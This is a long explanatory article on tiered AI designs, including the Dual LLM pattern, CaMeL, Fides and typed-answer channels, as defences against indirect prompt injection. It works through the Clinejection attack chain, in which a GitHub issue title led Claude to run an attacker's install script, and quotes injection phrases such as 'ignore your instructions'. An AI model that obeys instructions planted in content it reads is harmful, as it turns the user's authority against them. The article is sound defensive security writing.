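# Tiered AI systems as a security measure: small models that read, capable models that are restricted

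## What is a tiered AI system, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

A tiered AI system divides an application's work between models with different sizes and permissions. Small, fast models process incoming text, images or sensor data first. A larger, more capable model does the harder work, but the system restricts what it can read, which tools it can use or when it runs. Many companies build systems this way to save money. Security researchers propose a similar design to defend against attackers who hide instructions in the material a model processes.

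Those attackers target agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that their outputs cause actions. A tool is any function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it, such as sending an email, executing a command or paying a bill. An agent that handles a company's invoices might have tools for opening the mailbox, looking up suppliers and scheduling payments. Because anyone who knows the address can write to that mailbox, most of what arrives there is untrusted input, meaning any text, image or sensor data that someone other than the user or operator could have shaped.

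### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing instructions in input so that a model follows them as if they came from its user. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, for example to make a chatbot ignore its rules. An indirect injection arrives in content that the agent fetches or receives, such as a web page, an email, or a line of white text at the foot of an invoice. Tiered designs mostly target indirect injection, where the user is honest but an attacker controls some of the content the agent reads.

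The attack works because a language model takes in the operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched document as a single sequence of text. The model computes its next words from everything in this context window (the text it processes at one time). Developers insert markers to separate the operator's words from a document's and train models to respect them, but the markers are part of the same sequence, and training only makes the model more likely to respect them. Programs can avoid a similar problem with databases by sending commands and customer data separately, so that a customer's name can't be run as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

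The usual first response is to fence the untrusted text by putting it in quotation marks or tags and telling the model to obey nothing inside. GitHub Next's *Canary* recommends fencing as a baseline but rejects it as a boundary, because the fence is one more instruction in the same context window as the text it should contain. A long context can dilute that instruction, and hostile text can outweigh it by being more specific, more recent or more persuasive. *Canary* gives the example of a proposed change to a software package. One edit adds a note to the documentation, addressed to automated reviewers, that claims priority over their normal instructions and asks them to call the change safe. Another edit makes the package run a script on installation. A model reviewing the change has to read the note to do its work. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*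 (Gavish, 2026), from Google's AI security team, says that indirect injection is not a problem that can be solved once and then left alone.

Models resist many injections, so researchers measure how often attacks succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes, with or without an attack present. Both measures are needed, because an agent that refuses to process any invoice has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero. Even a low attack success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each poisoned email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 emails give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success.

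The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed input to a model or use the system's capabilities. An agent's attack surface grows with every new source of untrusted input and every new tool. An incident in early 2026 shows how the two combine.

### The Clinejection incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an automated workflow to sort incoming GitHub issues, the public reports in which users describe bugs. Each new issue started Claude, Anthropic's model, with access to the repository and a set of tools. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, the first-hand disclosure by the security researcher who found the flaw, traces how a stranger could get from the title of an issue to a published release of Cline:

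1. The attacker opens an issue. The title looks like an error report, and it goes on to say that a helper package must be installed before the analysis continues. The workflow pastes the title straight into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude runs the installation command. The package comes from the attacker's copy of the repository and contains a script that runs automatically before installation, so the model gets no chance to inspect it.
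3. The script attacks the cache, a store of files that GitHub shares among a repository's workflows to save build time. No workflow can overwrite an existing entry, so the script floods the cache with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then evicts the least recently used entries, and the script fills the vacant places with poisoned ones.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC the nightly release workflow restores the poisoned files and executes the attacker's code. This workflow holds the tokens for publishing Cline to npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and to two marketplaces for editor extensions.
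5. The attacker publishes a release with a stolen token. A nightly token is enough for a production release, because the marketplaces tie tokens to a publisher and Cline used one npm package for both.

Khan reproduced the opening steps in a mirror of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time, executed his payload in every attempt. This counts against the idea that a capable model will notice the attack. It is a weak test of fencing, though, because Cline's prompt put the title after a bare label with nothing around it.

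The maintainers had taken some care, limiting the workflow to reading the repository and writing to issues. The shared cache provided a way around that limit, and neither it nor the theft of the tokens has anything to do with AI. Khan also says that each technique was already well documented and that the new part was a low-effort way in.

He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, followed up three times without an answer, and published on 9 February. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was identical to the previous version, but the release had one added line that installed OpenClaw,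 a legitimate open-source AI agent that runs on the user's machine. Cline withdrew the release about eight hours later.

The attack very probably followed these five steps. When Khan published, he called the triage workflow the most obvious path but said the initial route was unclear. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) describes using an AI-assisted investigation tool on the public archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue, number 8904, which an account with a name imitating GitHub's own had opened on 28 January. Its title closely followed test payloads that Khan had left in a public repository. Khan had also seen suspicious failures in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, a few days after that issue was opened. Bargury could not recover the script that the title led to, so the step from that issue to the stolen token remains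 an inference.

Some accounts also overstate the damage. Likhith (2026) counted about 4,000 downloads in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, a report from StepSecurity, whose monitoring flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The security vendor behind grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* presented that figure as a count of machines. *numeric precision matters*, from the registry's operators at npm, explains that a download is any successful delivery of a package file, including deliveries to automated build servers, mirrors and robots that fetch every package for analysis. The number of developers' machines that ended up with OpenClaw is unknown and probably well below 4,000. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. It also reports that a researcher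 at Endor Labs rated the overall impact low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. However, the attacker could have used the same token to release something much more harmful.

### Injections on the public web

One incident doesn't show how often people try this. The best public measurement comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published on 23 April 2026. Google's threat-intelligence staff searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages, for well-known injection phrases such as variants of "ignore your instructions". A simple phrase search mostly turned up research papers and security articles about prompt injection, so they had Gemini, Google's model, classify the intent of each suspicious passage and judge whether it belonged to the page around it. People then reviewed the results.

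Most of the remaining cases were not serious attacks. Some site owners had hidden text to change an AI assistant's tone or add useful context to its summary. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, or wanted to keep AI agents away; one page directed agents to an address that streams endless text. The malicious group contained a few attempts to steal data and some commands to delete every file on the reader's machine. Google judged these attempts crude and the deletion commands unlikely to succeed. It found no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

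Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between its November 2025 and February 2026 snapshots, but gives no absolute count. The increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000. Google also does not state whether it corrected for differences in snapshot size. The study therefore supports the claim that the category grew over those three months, but does not show how many pages carry an attack.

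The search probably also misses many injections. Common Crawl skips sites with login walls, which excludes most social media, and a search for familiar phrases misses unfamiliar ones. Private email, support tickets and invoices are not on the public web at all. An attacker who has found an agent with a dangerous tool can send it one message instead of planting text across the web and waiting. The low sophistication of web injections is therefore little reassurance to a company whose agent reads a public inbox. Google expects both the scale and sophistication of attacks to grow as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

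### Gates, readers and routers

Three different arrangements go by the name of tiering, and they protect against different things. The invoice assistant can serve for all of them.

A gate classifies input as safe or harmful and passes on what it judges safe, unchanged. *A small model checks each incoming invoice for text that seems to address an AI, blocks the suspicious ones, and passes the rest unaltered to the capable model, which reads them and schedules the payments.* Canary is a gate. Any attack the gate misses reaches the capable model in full.

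A reader processes the input for a planner, the capable model that decides which actions to take. For example, a reader without tools extracts the supplier, amount and due date from an invoice, and the planner decides whether to pay without seeing the document. The best-known form of this design is the Dual LLM pattern. In this design, the attacker's words need not reach the planner, but the values the reader returns can still be false.

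A router decides whether a cheap model or a more capable one will handle a request. For example, a classifier might send routine one-page invoices to the cheap model and disputed invoices in several currencies to the expensive one. Routing does not separate reading from acting. The chosen model gets the original document, so if that model also has the payment tool, the same model reads the attacker's text and can make payments.

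Designers often combine these arrangements, and a system can look like one while functioning as another. Developers first used small models in these pipelines to reduce cost and increase speed. They compressed language models to run on phones, and later placed cheap models in front of expensive ones. *Interfaze* (Khurdula, Agarwal and Khemlani, 2026), a February paper from the company JigsawStack, describes a developed version. Small specialised models extract text from documents, transcribe speech, parse charts and detect objects. Another layer merges their output with search results into a compact record, limited to a fixed amount of text. The record contains short observations, named items, the relations between them, and where each came from. The large model receives this record and a condensed form of the user's question. It never receives raw pixels, sound or whole websites.

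Khurdula and colleagues justify their design by saying that running a large model over a full PDF or an hour of audio is expensive and brittle, although on a diagram the design could look like a reader protecting a planner. They report that most of the computation moves to the small models, and that removing the document and chart parsers lowers scores by 4 to 7 points on two tests of diagram and chart reading. They list delay among the system's main problems. They mention quick safety checks on incoming data, but their experiments measure accuracy and involve no attacker.

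Two details are a concern if the system is used as a defence. First, the record's observations are free text drawn from documents, and the filter scores them for confidence and relevance, so a sentence an attacker places in an invoice could reach the large model. Second, the large model only writes the final answer, while a small trained component decides whether to run code or search further, based on the current input and a summary of it. The large model reads less, but the component that chooses the actions is more exposed to an attacker's text.

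### What "restricted" can mean

The capable model can therefore be restricted in several ways. The system can limit what the model reads, as in the invoice example, where the planner sees three fields and no document. It can also limit the model's tools, as when the assistant reads every invoice in full but can only draft payments for a clerk to release. Finally, it can limit when the model runs, or for whom. The model might start only after a cheaper model escalates a case, or only when named employees request it. A vendor who advertises a restricted model may mean any of these limits, and an attacker may face only one of them.

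Cline's triage workflow was permissive on all of them. Claude read the raw title and had access to a shell (a tool that executes arbitrary commands), and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the workflow. Tightening any one of these would have broken the chain of steps described above, but some changes would have made the workflow much less useful than others. Letting only trusted contributors trigger it would have kept outsiders' titles from the model, but the workflow was meant to sort outsiders' reports. A model without tools could have read the title and returned one label from a fixed list, for ordinary software to attach to the issue. An attacker who fully controlled that model could only have mislabelled an issue, but the maintainers would have lost the written first responses they also wanted from the bot. Switching to a cheaper or stronger model, which is all a router does,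 would still have left a model with shell access reading the title.

Khan recommended limiting the model's tools to reading files and running the few GitHub commands that triage needs, with no shell and no ability to write or edit files. Cline removed the workflow altogether, and Rizwan writes that any future automation will be read-only and have no shell. He says that giving a model shell access while it processes untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user shell access.

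## Why should separating the model that reads from the model that acts limit an attacker?

Operating-system designers faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. A program that accepts data from strangers probably contains mistakes, and an attacker who exploits one can use whatever powers the program has. Designers therefore usually give the exposed part of the program fewer powers, so that a successful attack achieves less. Tiering does the same for a language model, which an attacker can mislead with ordinary sentences.

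### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) advises giving every program and every user only the privileges the job requires. This principle of least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The paper also recommends keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, because normal use doesn't reveal their flaws and someone has to find them by inspection.

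Least privilege is harder to apply when a program needs its powers for legitimate work. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a protected directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them typed the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite that file because the compiler had permission to write to it, even though the user did not.

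Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, without being able to indicate which one it was using for a given write. He recommends capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file but could not give it one for the billing file, because the user would not have one.

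An agent that reads email is a confused deputy in this sense, because it holds the user's authority and a stranger can influence how it uses that authority. McKerchar notes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, that the agent follows injected instructions with the user's privileges while the user never sees the attack. The agent is also harder to fix than the compiler, whose code stored the user's file name separately, so a programmer could attach the right authority to it. A language model can't reliably keep the user's sentences apart from the attacker's, which is a reason to divide the work between components.

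### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

The closest precedent for that division comes from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its server needs superuser privileges, which give complete control of the machine, to check passwords and open terminals for users. It also has to process complicated network data from anyone who connects, before verifying who they are. In the original design the same process did both, so a bug in the network code could let a stranger take control of the whole machine.

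In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) split each connection between two processes. An unprivileged child process handles all the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused user identity and can access only an empty directory. A privileged monitor waits for requests from the child. To prove the server's identity, for example, the child sends the monitor a value to sign and receives a signature, but never the private key. The monitor accepts a short list of request types, tracks which are valid at each stage of the login, and shuts down if it receives anything else.

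Provos and colleagues assume in their security analysis that the attacker has taken complete control of the unprivileged child process. With privilege separation, about two thirds of OpenSSH's code (17,589 of roughly 26,000 lines) runs without privileges. By their back-of-the-envelope estimate, two thirds of new bugs should therefore no longer give an attacker extra privileges, if bugs are spread evenly. Their review of past vulnerabilities is more convincing. Separation would have contained each one they examined, including a flaw in an external compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. It slowed an uncompressed login only slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. OpenSSH later made privilege separation mandatory.

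An attacker who controlled the child could still open local network connections, collect some information about the system or use up its resources. They could also send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a bug. Provos and colleagues therefore stress the need to audit the interface between the two processes carefully.

Much of this carries over to agents, especially the assumption that the exposed component has already been compromised. The interface between the components carries over less well. OpenSSH's two processes exchange messages in fixed formats that ordinary code can check, and the monitor can verify a password itself. A reader model that summarises an email returns free text, which could contain another injection. If it extracts a bank account number from an invoice, ordinary code can check the number's format, but needs an independent record to check that the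 account belongs to the supplier.

### The Dual LLM pattern

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the Dual LLM pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). The pattern combines two model instances with a controller, ordinary software that runs the models, stores values and executes actions. Willison calls the planner the privileged LLM and the reader the quarantined LLM, and expects the reader to "go rogue at any moment".

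His example is a user who asks for a summary of their latest email:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner issues a command to fetch the latest email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name, without showing the text to the planner.
4. The planner issues a command for the reader to summarise `$VAR1`.
5. The controller inserts the real text into the reader's prompt, and the reader returns a summary.
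6. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and informs the planner that it is ready.
7. The planner issues a command to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. The reader might try to follow it, but it has no deletion tool, so it can only return a bad summary. The planner may well have a deletion tool, but it receives only the name `$VAR1` in place of the email's content.

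Willison allows one exception, when the reader sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the output is exactly one of those categories and then pass it to the planner. Without this exception, the planner could never treat a complaint differently from an invoice. Later designs pass on other values that software can check, such as numbers.

Willison calls his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity is also a security risk, because a single new feature that leaks untrusted text to the planner would undo the protection. Passing the text through a chain of models doesn't make it safe, since a hijacked model can reproduce the injection in its output.

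He also worries that a hijacked reader could trick the user into leaking data. It could write a summary that contains private data in encoded form, with a suggestion to paste it into a certain website to see a funny picture. The controller can block links and images, which is necessary because just loading an image can send data to the server that hosts it. But the controller can't stop a user from following plausible advice.

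These reasons don't undermine the central claim that an email's text can't reach the deletion tool through the planner, but they do show that the pattern protects against fewer harms than "quarantined" might suggest. In April 2025 Willison added a note that Google DeepMind researchers had identified a potential flaw in the pattern and published a more developed design called CaMeL.

### Rules for combining powers

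Most developers won't build a controller with variables, but they can use simpler rules to decide which capabilities to keep apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the requested data and send it out. In his example, an attacker emails an assistant and asks it to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison directs the warning at users who connect tools from different suppliers, because no single supplier can see or prevent the combination.

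The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, covers harmful actions as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

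Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, has access to the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could make it forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by limiting it to mail from trusted senders, running it without access to sensitive data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without human approval or another reliable check, although people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

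An agent may also change its configuration during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with open access to the internet and no access to internal systems, then switches permanently to internal systems with outside communication disabled. Its context may still contain an attacker's instructions after the switch, but the agent cannot send anything out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule as the best practical advice available, but soon updated the post to object that Meta's diagram labels the combination of untrustworthy input and changing state as "safe". An agent with no access to private data or sensitive systems can still do harm if strangers can steer its actions. For example, Meta's research assistant, which may submit forms to any website, could submit whatever an attacker wants.

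Meta could reply that any system where a change would do serious harm counts as sensitive, so such an agent already has all three properties. This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. Cline's triage workflow held no publishing tokens, so a developer could have counted only two properties. The rule classifies the workflow correctly only if "access" includes everything the agent can reach indirectly, such as the release workflow behind the shared cache.

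Meta's rule is based on an older one that is stricter on this point. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a policy for browser code, tells programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. A language model resembles code in an unsafe language, because the right input can make it do something its developer didn't intend. If a model counts as unsafe code, Chromium's rule doesn't let it have high privilege when it reads untrustworthy input. Meta divides privilege into access and action and lets such a model keep one of them, and Willison's objection applies to that permission.

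Meta's wording is also unclear about whether an agent's own memory counts as state. Many agents save notes for later sessions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that injected text can enter these notes and influence the agent afterwards. An agent that reads a malicious page on Monday and saves a note about it could act on that note on Tuesday, in a session that seems to involve no untrustworthy input.

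Each component of a tiered system can satisfy both rules, since the reader that takes untrusted input can't act, and the planner that can act takes no untrusted input. But checking each component separately isn't enough, because the application as a whole still has all three powers and values pass from the reader to the planner's tools. Meta advises developers to look for ways to interrupt the full path from untrustworthy input through sensitive access to an outside effect. In a tiered system, that path runs through the variables.

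### Four arguments for tiering

The simplest argument for tiering is that a hijacked reader has no tools, but this holds for a reader of any size. Willison describes two instances of a language model and doesn't require the reader to be the smaller one. In the same article, he considers small models for the opposite role. He hoped to run them on his own devices to call tools, a task he thought didn't need all of GPT-4's capabilities.

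The reader can still influence what the planner's tools do through the values it returns. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a planner that has a reader find an email address in untrusted text, then sends a message to that address without seeing it. An attacker who hijacks the reader can make it return the attacker's own address, and the planner will send the message there. Removing the reader's tools limits the attacker to actions in the plan but doesn't make those actions safe.

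How much this matters depends on the application. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another system in which a separate reader checks each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The system then emails the invoices to the accounting department. An attacker can get a malicious file included, but could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice. The malicious file also can't affect how the system treats other files, because each file has its own reader. An attacker has far more to gain when the reader supplies the account number for a payment.

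A second argument is that the planner never receives the attacker's words, which protects its choice of actions. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The planner fixes two steps in advance, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can change the body of the email, but can't add a third step or a new recipient. If the reader's answer determines which of several planned actions to take, the attacker may be able to choose among them.

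This protection again comes from the channel between the models and doesn't depend on the reader's size. It disappears if the reader passes along a free-text summary, as the small models in Interfaze do, because an injection can survive summarising. A drawback is that a planner without access to the email can't detect when the request no longer makes sense, for instance because the boss has written to cancel the meeting.

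The claim that a narrow component is easier to audit and replace needs more qualification. Separation made OpenSSH easier to audit because it shrank the privileged code, which programmers could read line by line. In a tiered AI system, the privileged model is usually the largest, and nobody can inspect a language model of any size that way. People can inspect only the controller and the list of values it lets through.

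Developers can test a narrow reader more thoroughly than a general assistant because they know what its output should look like. However, tests with a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who adapts. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* discusses research in which adaptive attacks defeated 12 published defences, even though the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. Small size also doesn't provide separation by itself. Pirch and colleagues note that agents with deliberately minimal code may be easier to audit but don't automatically isolate their parts.

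Being able to replace the reader is a more solid benefit. If the controller enforces the format of the reader's output, a company can replace the reader without giving the new one more power than the old one had. This would also be true if the reader were a large model.

The weakest of the four arguments is that a less capable model can do less harm if hijacked. Testing this properly would mean hijacking weak and strong models with the same tools and comparing the damage. The case for the Dual LLM pattern doesn't rest on any such result, and there are good reasons to doubt the claim. Many harmful actions take a single tool call, so the model needs little skill. In the Clinejection attack, the model only had to run one installation command, and the attacker's script did the rest. A weaker model may also be easier to fool.

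The argument is more plausible for attacks that require the model to improvise over many steps, such as exploring an unfamiliar network and working out which files are valuable, because a weak model might fail where a strong one would succeed. But this applies only to a model with tools. If the reading model has none, the remaining harm consists of false values and misleading text, much of which the attacker can write in advance.

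Using a small model as the reader helps keep costs down. In Willison's example, the planner produces three outputs and the reader one, for a task a single agent could do by fetching the email and summarising it. The invoice system needs a reader for every file. OpenSSH's separation added a few milliseconds to a login, but an extra call to a language model takes noticeable time and money. If every incoming message needs its own reader, the reader's price may determine whether a company can afford the design. A company that could afford to use its most capable model as the reader would lose none of the protection described here, so long as that instance had no tools and its text never reached the planner.

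### What the argument assumes

Separation limits an attacker only if the user is honest, the planner is uncompromised and the controller doesn't leak, and each of these conditions can fail in ordinary use.

Willison's pattern treats everything the user types as trustworthy. A user who copies text from a malicious website into the request delivers the injection straight to the planner. In a public chatbot, the user may be the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for that case. In their example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database query for current offers, then removes the message from the context before the model writes its reply, so the customer's arguments can't influence the quote.

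The planner's context also contains more than the user's request. Pirch and colleagues describe how agents such as OpenClaw build it from saved memory, tool descriptions, and skills, which are installable packages that extend what the agent can do. In February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills. The description of such a skill would reach the planner as trusted text without passing through the reader. The planner can also make mistakes, which the Dual LLM pattern does not prevent.

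Pirch and colleagues therefore treat every language model in an agent as untrusted, including the one that plans. They compare such a model to a computer user who may have fallen for a phishing email, and want the surrounding software to enforce limits that hold even if the model has been deceived. In its security guidance for companies, OpenAI similarly advises that authorisation controls must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned. The designer of a tiered system can therefore also restrict the planner's tools, for example by letting it pay only suppliers already on file.

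The controller has to enforce all of this, and it can have bugs like any other software. An error message that quotes an email's subject line could carry an injection to the planner. Pirch and colleagues also describe how a malicious skill can change where the system looks for its programs. When the planner calls a trusted tool, the attacker's version runs instead, with the authority intended for the original. Leaks can also bypass the controller through something like Cline's shared build cache.

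## What may the reader pass to the capable model?

In the Dual LLM pattern, the planner works with names such as `$VAR1` and never sees the values behind them. Few useful agents can work that way throughout. A coding agent, for example, can't fix a bug without information about it. Designers therefore let the reader report something back, and the system's security depends on the form of that report.

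Letting the reader send free text undoes the separation, because a hijacked reader can pass the attacker's instructions on to the planner. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested this by inserting into bug reports a request to copy and paste a given text. The reader, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, passed the text on every time.

### How much a channel can carry

One way to compare the alternatives is to count bits. A channel that allows n different messages carries at most log₂ n bits per message. A reader that must answer with one of 8 labels can convey at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A reader that may write 100 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model produces), each from a vocabulary of 50,000, can convey up to 100 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,560 bits. An honest summary uses only a small part of that capacity, but an attacker can pick any of the possible messages.

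For the invoice assistant, the options from narrowest to widest are:

- A reference that the planner can't open tells it only that the controller has stored, say, an account number under some name. It learns nothing about the number.
- A fixed category such as "invoice", "reminder" or "complaint" carries at most 3 bits if there are 8 categories.
- Typed values carry more. An amount in cents below one million euros takes about 27 bits, and a due date within the next year takes 8 or 9.
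- A structured record carries the sum of its fields, here about 38 bits for a category, an amount and a date. Lists make records much larger, because every item adds its own fields.
- A compressed summary is free text with a length limit. At 100 characters, with 95 printable characters to choose from, it can carry about 660 bits.

The bit count doesn't measure how the planner will interpret the bits. A sentence telling it to pay a bill at once might be ten tokens long, or about 156 bits. Six invoice amounts carry as many bits, but a planner that receives them in fields marked as amounts is very unlikely to interpret them as an instruction. A record loses this advantage if even one field, such as "notes", is free text, because an attacker can put instructions there just as they could in a summary.

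A narrow channel also doesn't make the answer true. An attacker's invoice might persuade the reader to report 9,400 euros instead of 940, or to label a fraudulent bill "recurring, already approved". Both answers have the right format, and even a one-bit answer can do harm if it decides whether to pay. The attacker has added no new instruction but has still chosen the amount or the branch. Data-flow integrity is the stronger property that untrusted input can neither choose between planned branches nor set the critical values of an action. Even passing a reference doesn't provide it, because the planner never sees the account number behind `$VAR1`, but the bank still receives that number, which the attacker may have set.

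### Fixing the plan early

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models, so each of their six design patterns protects the agent by limiting the tasks it can do.

The most restrictive design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions, such as sending a customer the link to their last order. It never sees the action's result, so text injected there can't influence it, but the model also can't answer a question about the order.

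Plan-then-execute, used in the example of emailing a schedule to the boss, fixes the list of tool calls first, so it can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on the result of the last one. Map-reduce, used in the invoice-sorting example, gives each document its own reader and then combines the answers. The combining step must be either ordinary software that still works when a few answers are false or a model that receives only values software has checked. Because each reader sees only one document, no reader can compare two. The Dual LLM pattern is more general, since the planner can call a reader whenever the task requires one. Context minimisation, the remedy for the car dealer's chatbot, deals with attacks by the user.

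Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. They find that three patterns suit an email and calendar assistant, but only the Dual LLM pattern suits a software engineering agent.

In the remaining pattern, code-then-execute, the planner writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives. CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design that Willison pointed to in 2025, works this way. For an invoice, the program might be:

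```
invoice = mail.read("latest invoice from Acme")
amount  = reader("total due, as a number", invoice)
account = suppliers.lookup("Acme")
bank.pay(account, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the interpreter labels data by origin and enforces policies on each tool call. In this example, the account comes from the company's own register and the amount from the invoice. A policy could require every account to come from the register and cap any amount taken from an invoice. The attacker could still inflate the bill up to the cap. If the interpreter works correctly, CaMeL guarantees that the agent makes only calls that are in the program and comply with the policies. CaMeL can't handle tasks where the planner must read the documents before it can write the program, and someone has to write the policies.

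*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of a restricted subset of Python for these programs. Features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to establish in advance where information can flow. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditionals.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a less rigid design from Microsoft. Its planner chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does, while the controller attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Combined data inherits the restrictions of all its sources, so anything computed from a trusted and an untrusted value is untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and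 Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

The planner's context has labels too. Once an untrusted email enters the context, the controller can refuse consequential calls, such as sending mail to an outside address. That rule alone would stop many agents after their first email, so Fides stores a tool's result in a variable, as Willison proposed, but only if the result would otherwise change the context's label. When the planner needs information from the hidden value, a reader without tools answers in a fixed format that the software enforces. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both CaMeL and Fides as implementations of the Dual LLM pattern because they keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

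Costa and colleagues also define which tasks a planner can solve without looking inside its variables. They call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Sending today's schedule to the boss is data-independent, since the agent can forward the calendar through a variable. Completing the tasks due today in a to-do app isn't, because the agent has to read the list to learn which tools to call.

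Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with injected instructions. With suitable policies enforced, Fides stopped every attack. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including Fides, so hiding data in variables wasn't enough. With the policies enforced, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. Hiding and revealing data reduced utility by 6.3% when the policies were off. AgentDojo is older than Fides, so its attacks weren't designed to defeat Fides.

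### Typed answers and short hints

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, develop the idea of fixed-format answers. Their planner may read what the reader returns if it consists of integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, or choices from a list that the developer has vetted. None of these types can hold a sentence, and the system limits the length of lists so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers. They built three agents:

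- The shopping agent's reader turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner sees the median scores and the number of reviews, so a single malicious review has little influence.
- The calendar agent's reader turns an email thread into a list of predefined time slots. A description of the meeting goes into the calendar through a variable that the planner can't open.
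- The bug-fixing agent's reader turns a bug report into a bug type, an estimate of how difficult the fix is, and a list of suspicious passages given by file and line number. Another model proposes three fixes from this record. A judge that has seen the report picks one and returns only its number.

The bug record can carry far more information than any of the other channels. In a repository with 4,000 files of 1,000 lines each, one passage takes about 35 bits, so a list of ten takes about 350.

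Twin Agent lets the reader pass free text, but only in short hints. An Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and it sends hints to a Safe Agent that acts without seeing the untrusted source. At each step the Explore Agent reads the Safe Agent's history, so it only has to supply what is missing for the next action. Each hint can be at most 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo. A detector blocks hints that look like injections, and the Safe Agent gets a reminder that hints are untrusted. The design relies on short injections rarely succeeding against the strongest models.

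The table shows each agent's utility and attack success rate without and with the defence.

| Source | Test and model | Defence | Utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and colleagues | Shopping, GPT-4o | Typed answers | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
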